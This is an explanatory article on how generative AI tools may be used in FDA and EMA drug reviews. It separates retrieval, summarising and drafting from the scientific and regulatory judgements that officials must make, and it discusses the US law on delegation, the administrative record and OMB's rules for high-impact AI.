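# What Generative AI May and May Not Do in Drug Review

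## Who decides on a drug application, and where does generative AI enter?

A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States or the European Union until a public authority has approved it. In the United States, that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the scientific evaluation of most medicines with a new active ingredient, and the European Commission decides whether to approve them. The company submits an application, also called a dossier, containing its data and documents on the product. Agency experts, called reviewers at the FDA and assessors at European agencies, examine the application and write up their conclusions.

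Since 2025, FDA reviewers have had an in-house tool called Elsa that uses generative AI, which is software that produces new text, code or images in reply to an instruction. (Since November 2026, the FDA has written "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, under an executive order that covers all federal agencies. The meaning has not changed.) An agency that gives its staff such a tool needs a decision boundary, which is an explicit rule on which review tasks the tool may do, which it may do only under a stated check, and which it may not do. To set this boundary, the agency has to know where in a review people reach conclusions, and a single approval results from many documents written by many people.

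### One application at the FDA

A company files a new drug application (NDA) for a conventional drug and a biologics license application (BLA) for a biological product such as an antibody. *The New Drug Approval Process*, a set of slides by Margaret Kober from the FDA's Office of New Drugs, lists five parts of an application: administrative forms with the proposed labelling; summaries; and the full material on manufacturing quality, on laboratory and animal studies, and on trials in people. Reviewers therefore get their first overview of the data from summaries the company wrote.

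The 2025 law article *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* quotes earlier works that put a typical application at hundreds of thousands of pages. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, wrote in June 2025 that some exceed 500,000 pages, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*. In the quarterly figures of the FDA's *Submission Times*, the largest NDA submission was about 41 gigabytes in compressed form and the largest BLA submission about 66.5. About 98% of submissions of either type were under 1 gigabyte, presumably because most were additions to existing files and not new applications.

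The review team first checks that the application is complete. If it is not, the FDA can refuse to file it and must tell the company why within 60 days of receipt. The company can still have the application filed over protest, but Kober notes that it then gets no meetings and may not amend the application. FDA policy separates this check from judging whether the evidence is good enough. If a required report is in the file but raises a substantive concern, the team records a "filing review issue" and pursues it during the review itself. The FDA tells the company about such issues by day 74.

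According to *Step 4*, the FDA's public outline of the process, the team has 6 to 10 months to review a complete application. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the period is 8 or 12 months, including the 60-day filing period. Each member of the team does a full review of one section. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and chemists review manufacturing. They may rerun the company's analyses, go through individual trial records and send the company questions, known as information requests. Inspectors visit the factories, and they check trial sites for signs that someone has fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The FDA may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts about some questions, such as whether a statistically significant difference matters to patients.

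Staff at several levels then write reviews. Under the FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), a manual for its drug centre, each reviewer files a primary review. The team leader for that discipline signs it or, if they disagree, writes a second review explaining why. A cross-discipline team leader and the division director each write a further review. If an office director will sign the decision, that director also writes one, giving reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the team. The FDA has since extended an integrated review template, with a shared authoring tool, to all applications for new molecular entities and all original BLAs, so the disciplines now do more of their writing together.

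Before an approval, FDA staff and the company must also agree on the labelling, the official prescribing information, with nothing left open except minor editorial changes. A project manager assembles the reviews and inspection findings into an "action package" and drafts the action letter, which announces the decision to the company. The person who signs the letter is therefore usually not the person who wrote it. There are three kinds of letter:

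- An approval letter allows the company to market the drug, and comes with the agreed labelling.
- A tentative approval letter goes to a company whose drug cannot yet be marketed because of unresolved patent or exclusivity rights.
- A complete response letter withholds approval, sets out the deficiencies in detail and, where appropriate, names what the company would have to do about them.

Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications in the first review cycle, according to preliminary figures.

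A division director or an office director signs the decision on a drug application. The FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026) authorises listed officials to perform the Commissioner's functions in approving these applications, a power that carries legal duties. But the FDA's internal Equal Voice procedure allows for cases, such as policy decisions that cut across offices, in which someone other than the person with authority to sign makes the decision.

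### The route through the EU

In the centralised procedure, the company sends one application to the EMA. This procedure is compulsory for several kinds of products, including new cancer drugs and most biotechnology products. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), whose members come mostly from the national medicines agencies, appoints two of its members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Each leads a team of assessors, usually at a national agency, and these teams write the assessment reports that the rest of the committee relies on.

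The committee draws up a list of questions from the reports. The clock stops while the company answers, the teams revise their reports, and a second round follows if issues remain. The CHMP then adopts an opinion for or against approval by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Under Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, it has 210 days to reach this opinion, not counting clock stops. The opinion is a recommendation. The European Commission issues the marketing authorisation, normally within about two months, and nearly always follows the committee. Drafting and signing are more separate than at the FDA, since assessors in Stockholm or Madrid may draft the text, a committee in Amsterdam votes on it, and officials in Brussels issue the decision.

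### What the tools are

Most of the new tools rest on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text in reply to an instruction, or prompt. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) describe two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and turns the statistical correlations between tokens (words or pieces of words) into numbers called weights. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts those weights with labelled examples for particular tasks. An LLM on its own produces its answer from the weights and the prompt, without looking anything up. This is a serious limitation for a drug regulator because, as the European Medicines Agency points out, much of a regulator's work concerns new active substances, and the training text may contain nothing about them.

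Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way around this. The system searches a chosen set of documents, such as one company's application, for the passages that best match the question, then adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. This gives the answer a source that a reviewer can open. But if the search doesn't retrieve the relevant table, the model answers without it, and the answer may read just as well.

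An AI agent is a system built on a model that plans and carries out several steps with little human input. An agent asked to check the deaths in a trial might search for the patient narratives, extract the dates, write code to compare them with the dataset and draft a paragraph on the result. An early mistake carries through to every later step. When the FDA announced agents for its staff in December 2025, it said they had built-in guidelines that include human oversight. That describes how the agency intends to build its agents, but the technique itself does not guarantee oversight.

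The agencies' documents repeatedly use two terms for what can go wrong. Hallucination is output that looks plausible but departs from the source, the user's input or the facts, such as a summary that gives 12 deaths where the trial report gives 21. Automation bias is the human user's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The two compound each other, because a busy reader has little reason to question a false sentence that reads fluently. Even without hallucination, a summary can mislead by leaving out important information.

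### Where they can enter a review

The filing check is the most mechanical step, and much of it is comparing a file against a list. Oualikene-Gonin, Jaulent and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence integration in the drug lifecycle and in regulatory science*, report that the EMA already uses AI to flag missing documents in variations, which are changes to an existing authorisation. They also see a role for software that extracts and categorises data from an application's text, tables and images, then notifies the right assessor. Choosing whom to notify is a little more than clerical work, because it affects which assessor sees which data.

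Once the discipline reviews begin, a reviewer can use a generative AI tool to search the application, extract figures and summarise long reports. When the FDA launched Elsa in June 2025, it said the tool could summarise adverse events (harmful effects seen in patients) to support safety assessments. A statistician or pharmacologist can also use generative AI to write code for rerunning an analysis or building a database. The European Medicines Agency warns that such code can run without error and still contain wrong logic or mathematics, so staff should always review and test it.

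Generative AI can help with drafting at nearly every later point, from information requests and sections of a review to assessment reports and the action letter. The version of Elsa that the FDA released in May 2026 generates documents and searches large collections of them. Labelling talks produce many drafts of the same text, and the FDA named comparing labels as another use at the launch. Agents could link several of these tasks. The FDA listed pre-market reviews and "review validation" among their intended uses, and review validation would use AI for checking as well as drafting. These statements describe what the tools can do or are for, but give little idea of how often reviewers rely on them at any one step.

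AI does not sign the decision in any of these uses, but Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato (2025), in *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans*, asked whether it would serve the FDA as decision support or would have "undue influence" over the review. They are lawyers who advise companies and are partly interested in grounds for appeal, but their question is fair. An official who signs an action letter cannot read several hundred thousand pages of application and works mainly from the reviews in the action package, so anything the reviews leave out does not, for most purposes, affect the decision.

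In an invented example, a trial report contains four cases of serious liver injury. Three are labelled as liver injury, but the fourth is described in a patient narrative only as abnormal blood tests and a hospital stay. A reviewer asks a RAG tool for all cases of liver injury, and the search returns only the three labelled ones. The model summarises them as "three isolated cases" and quotes the report accurately each time. The reviewer compares every quotation with its source, as the European Medicines Agency recommends, and finds no error. The primary review then includes three cases, and so do the reviews above it. The model's word "isolated" may also be repeated in them, although someone else might have written "three cases on the drug and none on placebo".

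Human reviewers miss things too, and the company has always selected and phrased the data in its summaries. But reviewers know the company wrote them and read them with its interest in mind. They also work in separate disciplines, so a statistician may catch what a medical officer overlooked. That protection weakens if both query the same tool and its search misses the same narrative both times. A rule that only barred AI from approving or refusing medicines would not have changed any step in this case.

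## Which parts of a review need judgement?

People at a drug agency make two kinds of judgement. Scientific judgement is an expert's conclusion about what the evidence shows when the data and rules do not settle the question. Regulatory judgement is an official's conclusion about what to do given that evidence, such as approve the drug, refuse it, restrict its use or ask for more data.

In 2020 the FDA had to make both a scientific and a regulatory judgement about montelukast, a drug for asthma and allergic rhinitis that children commonly take. Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026) describe the case in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission*. Some patients had developed psychiatric and neurological problems. Whether the drug had caused them was a scientific judgement, and the data left it uncertain. What to do about the possible risk was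 a regulatory judgement. The FDA could, for example, require another study, add a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or narrow the approved use. Allergic rhinitis is bothersome but has several treatments, while asthma is more serious and has fewer. The FDA added the boxed warning and narrowed the use for rhinitis. Two officials could have agreed on how likely it was that the drug had caused the problems and still disagreed about whether to take those steps.

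The FDA makes a similar division in its form for benefit-risk assessment, the weighing of benefits against harms on which approval rests. Reviewers fill in a table with one column for "Evidence and Uncertainties" and another for "Conclusions and Reasons". Eggers and colleagues describe the columns as separating scientific facts from value-laden judgements. The separation is not quite complete, because someone has to choose which evidence goes in the first column. Elliott (2019) argues in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* that such judgements also affect how scientists collect, analyse and interpret data. A single review task, even one that looks like paperwork, can therefore need both kinds of judgement.

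### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The main criteria for choosing the degree are people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria.

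In a drug review, finding every report of liver trouble is acquisition. Grouping and counting the reports is analysis. Proposing a warning on the label is decision selection, and sending the company a letter is carrying out the decision. An AI agent could do all four in one run, and an agency might record the whole run only as "AI used in safety review".

Each stage in the scheme depends on the output of the one before it, so the scheme is not a scale of risk running from safe early stages to dangerous late ones. If a machine fully controls acquisition, the person who makes the decision can choose only among conclusions that the machine's search results allow.

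### Retrieval and extraction

Retrieval needs a definition of what to look for. Doctors at trial sites record side effects in their own words, and the company then matches each entry to a "preferred term" in MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary. MedDRA has more than 23,000 of these terms, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. FDA's *Conducting a Clinical Safety Review of a New Product Application* (2005) warns reviewers that "accidental injury" often includes fractures from falls, and that "edema" sometimes includes swelling of the face, which often means an allergic reaction. A tool that searches by preferred term could find every report listed under "fall" and still miss most of the falls, because they are listed under other terms. A wider search brings in more irrelevant reports, and deciding how far to widen it is a scientific judgement.

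Some of the evidence is missing from the application, so a search tool cannot find it. A company must submit the individual case report forms of patients who left a trial because of a side effect, but it may leave out those of patients it classed as "lost to follow-up". The FDA tells reviewers to be suspicious of that category and, if necessary, to request a sample of the forms.

Extracting data takes almost no judgement when the reviewer names the table and the cell. A tool may still copy the wrong figure, but someone can check for that error against the source. A request to "extract the rate of serious bleeding" does require judgement, because an application usually contains several such rates, which come from different sets of trials and may have different denominators. Suppose 10 of 500 patients have a bleed in a one-year trial, and 10 of 500 in a three-month trial. Both rates are 2%,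 but per 100 patient-years of treatment the first is 2 and the second is 8. The FDA expects the reviewer to pick the trials that give the best estimate and, where durations differ, to consider calculating the rate by time on the drug.

A reviewer must also choose whose opinion of an event's cause to accept. A company's table may count only the events that the trial doctors blamed on the drug. FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) discourages rates based on such counts because they introduce bias. An AI tool that copied these rates accurately would still reproduce the bias.

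### Summarising

Oualikene-Gonin and colleagues, several of whom work at the French medicines agency, describe annotating, extracting and categorising data as "low-added value and repetitive tasks". A hypothetical trial shows why summarising does not belong on that list, although many people would add it because they think a summary only repeats its source in fewer words.

Each arm of the trial has 600 patients. The summary lists only side effects seen in at least 1% of an arm, which is 6 patients. Three related liver terms occur as follows:

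| Term | Drug | Placebo | Reaches 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver term A | 4 (0.7%) | 1 (0.2%) | No |
| Liver term B | 3 (0.5%) | 1 (0.2%) | No |
| Liver term C | 2 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) | No |
| A, B and C grouped | 9 (1.5%) | 3 (0.5%) | Yes |

None of the three terms appears in the summary when they are listed separately, but grouping them shows that three times as many patients had liver trouble on the drug as on placebo. Both versions are accurate. They differ because of a scientific choice about whether the three terms describe one phenomenon, and a person or a tool makes that choice even if no one notices.

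The grouped figure is also correct only if no patient has more than one of the terms. If some patients do, the true count on the drug could be as low as 4. Someone has to check the individual patient records, because the three separate rows don't show whether any patient was counted more than once.

A split of nine cases to three is a signal but well short of proof. If the drug had no effect, chance alone would split 12 cases at least this unevenly between two equal arms about one time in seven. The split still gives a reviewer a reason to look further, which the ungrouped summary does not. The reviewer could check, for instance, whether liver enzymes rose more often on the drug, which the FDA says can support a suspicion based on a few serious cases.

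The 1% cutoff is also a choice. A 0.5% cutoff would include terms A and B, but as two small, apparently unrelated differences. A lower cutoff catches more real harms but also produces more false alarms, so whoever sets it has to weigh missed harms against false alarms. Under the FDA's labelling guidance, the cutoff for common reactions has to suit the size of the safety database, and it does not apply to rare, serious harms. The agency generally lists an event such as liver failure after only one or two reports, unless the drug clearly was not the cause. If even one of the nine patients had liver failure, a summary with a 1% cutoff would have left out something that probably belongs on the label.

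FDA officials have used similar examples. In one that Pink Sheet reported, suicidal thoughts fall below a 2% threshold for the label when analysts do not combine related terms. Jeng's FDA slides, *Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries (OCMQs) for Safety Signal Detection*, make the same point with anxiety on an unnamed "Drug X". The signal may become apparent only after the analyst adds panic attacks, panic disorder, nervousness and generalised anxiety disorder.

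### Why selecting information is already a decision

A reviewer could check every figure in the ungrouped liver summary against the trial report and find nothing wrong. Drapeau (2026), in *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority*, describes the same problem in drug manufacturing, where companies investigate departures from their procedures. In a hypothetical case, an agent searches ten years of records and returns five that it classes as relevant. A competent person can assess all five without learning that the search excluded a sixth, which mattered most. In Drapeau's words, "Human review can only operate on what reaches the human." The same reasoning applies to drug review.

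It makes sense to call such a selection a decision, because a competent person could have chosen differently and the choice limits what anyone can conclude afterwards. Leaving out the liver terms has much the same effect as a written finding that the liver data raise no concern, but without anyone's signature or reasons.

The FDA already expects its human reviewers to account for selections of this kind. In the 2005 guidance, it asks them to explain why they chose particular subsets of patients who dropped out, describe any search algorithm and its results, and comment on how they checked the company's coding. Where possible, they should search for cases without knowing who received the drug, so that their expectations don't affect what they count as a case. A colleague who disagrees can then challenge specific choices. If a tool groups and filters data without leaving a record, the reviewer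 can't give this account.

Every summary leaves things out, but even if each omission is a decision, an agency can still delegate some of them, because omissions differ greatly in how much they affect a review's conclusions. Dropping the third description of the trial's design changes no one's conclusion. A tool can also shorten a text without taking the choice away from the reviewer, for example by ranking all the side effects instead of deleting the ones below a cutoff, or by listing what it left out. The reviewer can then check the less prominent items, though they may not read to the end of the list.

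### Code, questions and deficiencies

Writing statistical code is close to mechanical once a statistician has specified the analysis. Specifying it takes judgement, and a vague request leaves that judgement to the model. Jeng describes FDA criteria for drug-induced muscle injury. One is a blood level of creatine phosphokinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases, above five times the upper limit of normal. This does not count if the level was already raised before treatment, or if the test results point to the heart muscle. Another is muscle pain with weakness and discoloured urine, all starting within seven days of each other. A model told only to "count the patients with muscle injury" has to choose numbers like these itself, and a medical officer may never read the code that contains them. Combining trials also takes judgement. The FDA prefers to pool trials that have the same comparator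 and similar durations, but the reviewer has to decide what is similar enough.

Drafting a question to the company takes little judgement once a reviewer has decided what to ask, but deciding takes a lot, because the reviewer has to notice a gap and think it worth pursuing. The wording also affects the answer. In the earlier example, where the search missed the fourth liver case, "Please discuss the three cases of liver injury" would get an answer about those three. "Please list every patient whose liver enzymes exceeded three times the upper limit of normal" would probably have revealed the fourth. If a tool drafts the question from its own summary, anything the summary omits may be missing from the company's answer too.

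The filing check for deficiencies is mostly mechanical, but deciding whether the evidence is adequate is one of the harder judgements in a review. *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*, a study of the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, points out that regulators can face countless uncertainties, from missing or conflicting information to random variation. Only some of these are deficiencies, and which ones are depends on the disease. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) accepts smaller trials for serious rare diseases, provided there is still substantial evidence that the drug works, and tolerates less uncertainty for a mild condition that has other treatments. A trial with 80 patients might therefore be a deficiency in an application for a hay fever drug but acceptable in one for a drug that treats a fatal childhood disease. An AI tool can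 report the trial's size in both cases, but deciding whether it is a deficiency requires scientific judgement about what 80 patients can show and regulatory judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

### Benefit-risk assessment, labelling and the decision letter

The FDA describes benefit-risk assessment as case-specific and defines it as "making an informed judgment" about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, taking into account the uncertainties about both. The agency also has to judge for the whole population that would take the drug, so it may reject a drug that some patients would accept.

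Part of weighing a drug's benefits against its harms is arithmetic. In multicriteria decision analysis, reviewers give each outcome a weight for its importance, multiply the weight by the change in the number of cases, and add up the results. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, a drug prevents 8 heart attacks or strokes and causes 10 major bleeds. With equal weights, the total is 8 − 10 = −2, and the drug does net harm. If a heart attack or stroke counts as 1.5 times as bad as a bleed, the total is 12 − 10 = +2. The total changes sign at a weight of 1.25, and reviewers can't determine from the trial data whether the right weight is above or below that.

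The FDA faced this problem in 2019 with ticagrelor, a drug that hinders blood clotting. The company wanted it approved for preventing first heart attacks and strokes. According to Eggers and colleagues, the initial assessment suggested that the drug caused more harm, such as major bleeding, than it prevented. An internal support team then asked the reviewers how important they considered each outcome and used their answers as weights in a formal analysis. A model could have done the calculations, but the weights came from the reviewers' own judgement. The exercise led the reviewers to re-examine some key uncertainties, and it ultimately supported a more confident decision to approve.

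Labelling mixes the two kinds of judgement, often in the same sentence. A side effect belongs on the label only if there is some basis to believe that the drug causes it, which the FDA calls "a matter of judgment". The factors include whether the effect is more common than on placebo, whether it increases with the dose, and whether related drugs cause it. Labelling also involves grouping side effects. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Unveils Its Own Medical Queries* (2022) gives the example of Latuda, an antipsychotic. The table on its label has a single line for "somnolence", which a footnote says covers four terms, including sedation. Deciding whether a risk needs a boxed warning, or whether to limit the approved use to patients who benefit most, is a regulatory judgement. A tool can more safely compare two drafts of a label or flag vague wording. The FDA discourages "well-tolerated", "rare" and "infrequent",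 and finding those words takes no judgement about the drug.

Much of a decision letter is standard text that a tool can assemble once the officials have decided. The exception is the list of deficiencies and remedies in a complete response letter. It matters greatly to the company whether the remedy is a new analysis or a new trial. A reviewer might write that longer follow-up "would have been useful". If a drafting tool turns that into a numbered deficiency, it has selected a decision, in Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, although the agency asked it only to write a letter. The official who signs can strike the item out, but only if they recognise that nobody on the team meant it as a condition.

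### Can rules settle these choices in advance?

One reply is that an agency can settle such choices before any application arrives and leave a machine to apply them. The FDA has done much of this for grouping side effects. Its Office of New Drugs keeps fixed lists of related terms, called OND Custom Medical Queries. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) describes 104 of them. The one for insomnia combines "initial insomnia", "middle insomnia" and "early morning awakening".

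Under FDA's *Good Review Practices* (2025), staff apply the entire set of queries to every application for a new molecular entity and every original application for a biological product. Each query has a narrow list of terms that make the condition very likely and a broad list of terms that only suggest it. Staff follow written rules to decide where each term belongs. "Aortic rupture" is a narrow term for haemorrhage because a ruptured aorta always bleeds. "Nausea" is excluded from the migraine query because it has too many other causes. Two reviewers classify each new dictionary term, and a committee settles any disagreement.

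This works for the liver example. If a fixed query contained the three terms, the analysis would show 9 against 3 regardless of who ran it or which tool they used. A rule set before the data exist also can't be tailored to them to give the answer someone hopes for. Drug labels may get similar rules, because *Introduction to MedDRA Labeling Grouping (MLG)* (2024), from CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, proposes a standard way to group the reactions they list.

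But with rules, other people make the judgement earlier. Proestel and colleagues write that the queries came from the medical judgement of more than 80 FDA reviewers, who had no way to calculate how strongly each term pointed to a condition. Another group of experts can choose different terms. The standard MedDRA query for acute pancreatitis leaves out alcoholic pancreatitis, presumably because alcohol explains it. The FDA's query includes it because a trial doctor may blame alcohol for what the drug did, or because heavy drinkers may be especially vulnerable to the drug. Even when software builds the groups, someone has to set a cutoff. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) recommends starting with a similarity threshold of 0.60 for including a term and raising it for a more refined selection.

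The evidence that the FDA's lists work is encouraging but limited. Proestel and colleagues used 459 late-stage trials to compare patients on drugs known to cause a reaction with patients in the control arms. A query passed if the reaction was more frequent in patients on the drug. The pass rate was 93% for the narrow lists, 94% for the broad lists, and 75% for the queries that also use data such as laboratory results. The last figure must mean three out of four, as only four such queries existed. The test was easy to pass, because any excess counted, however small. It also tested known reactions, while a reviewer of a new drug is looking for unknown ones.

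Even with the lists, FDA staff still have to look at individual terms, and they may build their own groups to suit a drug's pharmacology or the patients in a trial. The procedure explicitly does not cover how to interpret the results. When a query shows a difference, the reviewer has to see whether one term or many account for it, and consider timing, severity and biological plausibility. Most of the queries also work only on coded terms, so they would miss a patient whose liver injury is apparent only from a narrative. A grouping rule also helps only if the tool applies it, and a general-purpose model told to "summarise the side effects" will group them however its training and the prompt lead it to.

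Fixed rules help less with the later tasks. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022) recommend that more regulators use formal decision models, because these make trade-offs logical, transparent and auditable. That is a good reason to write the weights down but a weaker reason to fix them in advance, since the FDA holds that the relative importance of any consideration depends on the details of the application. The ticagrelor reviewers chose weights for that drug and use, and the process led them to return to the uncertainties in the data. Standard weights would have given them a total sooner, but probably less reason to question it.

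## What does the law require a human official to decide?

US law gives the decision on a new drug to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, gives the Secretary 180 days from filing, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. To refuse approval, the Secretary must find that at least one of seven grounds applies. One ground is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Substantial evidence means well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. An AI-generated statement that the evidence is sufficient does not meet that standard by itself. The Public Health Service Act also gives the Secretary the decision on biological products.

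In practice, the Secretary has delegated the power to the FDA Commissioner, who has delegated it to the office and division directors who sign action letters. US courts presume that an official may delegate to a subordinate unless Congress has provided otherwise. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to extend this presumption to outside bodies, though it accepted that an agency may ask them for facts and advice. An AI tool is neither a subordinate official nor an outside body, but the court's reasoning suggests that the FDA could use one for facts and advice and could not authorize it to approve drugs.

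In a few places, Congress specified which person must act. Only the Secretary or acting Secretary can suspend an approval immediately because of an imminent hazard, and the U.S. Code forbids delegating that power. Once a trial has begun on a design agreed with the FDA, the agency can change the agreement without the company's consent only if the director of the reviewing division decides in writing that a substantial scientific issue has emerged. The director must also offer the company a meeting and attend it. Under a 2007 amendment, a finished scientific review is the reviewer's own work, and managers may not alter it.

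These provisions assume that people review applications, but none of them forbids a reviewer from using software to search or draft. The latest amendment to section 355 listed in Counsel Stack's *New drugs* was made in November 2025 and only added a paragraph to the subsection on filing applications.

Section 355 lets the Secretary approve certain new uses of a drug based on "qualified data summaries" if acceptable safety data already exist and the company submits all the data behind the summaries. A lawyer could argue that Congress therefore ruled out relying on summaries alone for other applications. That argument has some force against a reviewer who reads only an AI summary of a trial, but much less against a director who reads the reviewers' reports, because directors have always worked that way.

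### How much must the deciding official read?

In the Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936), agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. The statute entitled them to a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". He meant that the official must consider the evidence and arguments, but need not sit through the hearing. An examiner could take the evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it.

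The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court compared him to a judge, who may not be questioned in this way, and ruled that he should never have had to answer. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it allowed such questions if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if the agency has made no findings a court could review.

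In a later case, *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), a new commissioner had signed rules on vitamins within two weeks of taking office, although the record ran to tens of thousands of pages. Opponents of the rules wanted to question him about what he had read. The appeals court in New York refused to allow it. The court presumed that he had considered the matter properly, and it accepted that a senior official has to rely on staff summaries.

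Under the 1936 ruling, a director can probably rely on a review whose author used AI to find and sort the evidence, as long as the author also considered that evidence. The case is harder when an AI summary reaches the director and no reviewer has compared it with the application. Hughes allowed sifting by *competent subordinates*, who can explain a choice, disagree with a colleague and answer for a mistake. The tool may be just a faster way to sift, but if no such person has considered the evidence, the director's signature does not make up for that. *Morgan* also interpreted a statute that required a hearing, so it applies most directly to a refusal after a formal hearing, which is rare for drugs. For an ordinary approval, it serves more as a principle than as a binding rule.

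The 1941 ruling makes violations of that principle hard to discover. In the earlier liver example, a company or patient group could not normally ask the director whether they knew the search had missed a fourth case. It is less clear that the ruling would protect the reviewer's prompts and the tool's answers, because software has no private reasoning of the kind the Court wanted to shield. The government could still try to withhold them under a separate privilege for internal advice and drafts.

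### Reasons and the record

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under the usual test, from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* ruling, the agency must have examined the relevant data and explained its decision satisfactorily, and it fails if it ignored an important aspect of the problem. The court looks at the reasons the agency had at the time, and lawyers can't supply better ones later.

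This test applies to the decision, whatever tools the staff used. If the fourth liver case was important and the FDA never considered it, the agency cannot defend the decision on the ground that its search tool missed the case. A sound, well-explained decision does not become arbitrary because a model wrote the first draft.

The closest US case on generative AI is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, in which McMahon (2026) ruled against the termination of more than 1,400 grants. An official from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He put its answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants for termination. ChatGPT classed one project to digitise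 old medical books with movable flaps as promoting inclusivity. The endowment's acting chairman did not know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons, and he testified that some were insufficient or made no sense. DOGE staff typed his name at the bottom of the termination letters.

McMahon found that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not rule on the claims that they were arbitrary and capricious, so the case does not settle whether an agency can adopt a model's reasons as its own. To find out who had decided, she looked beyond the signature to emails and testimony. She also rejected AI as an excuse, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. In drug review, FDA directors,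 unlike DOGE, have the authority to decide. But if they approved whatever a tool proposed, a challenger could still argue that they had not exercised that authority.

The plaintiffs learned of DOGE's use of ChatGPT only because the court enforced the rules on records. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The judge held that the record must include everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly" and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of how DOGE had used ChatGPT.

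By that definition, an AI summary that shaped a drug review belongs in the record even if the reviewer did not attach it. The FDA's own regulations require the file to document the basis for significant decisions, including employees' recommendations and disagreements. But the summary may no longer exist. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that new guidance requires agencies to decide case by case what to keep. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the retention rules do not cover AI use for "personal convenience." A reviewer could reasonably treat a summary as a personal reading aid and delete it, and a court could later regard it as material the agency had considered.

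### Does the White House memorandum cover drug review?

Federal agencies must also follow M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that Vought (2025) issued under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety. It also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The healthcare category covers matters such as medical devices, diagnosis and treatment. Drug approval is not among the 15 categories, but the list is not exhaustive.

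Drug approvals affect health, so a review tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. Vought states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agency must test a high-impact tool before deployment, write an impact assessment and have an independent reviewer within the agency examine it, monitor the tool, and train its users. People affected by the decision must have access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

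The government's personnel office gives the most detailed reading of "principal basis." In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) calls the test "functional, not formal," meaning that it depends on what actually supplies the justification for the decision. If an official reviews the source documents and reaches an independent conclusion, an AI summary is generally not a principal basis. If the official only restates the AI's reasons or approves its output without that review, the summary is a principal basis. Kupor expects the official to be able to reach the same result from the source documents.

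His memo is about job applicants and doesn't bind the FDA's drug reviewers, but its test is easy to apply to their work. In the liver example, the reviewer checked the summary's quotations against their sources but didn't review the underlying record. If such a summary determined the safety conclusion, the tool would probably be high-impact under Kupor's reading, despite the reviewer's careful check.

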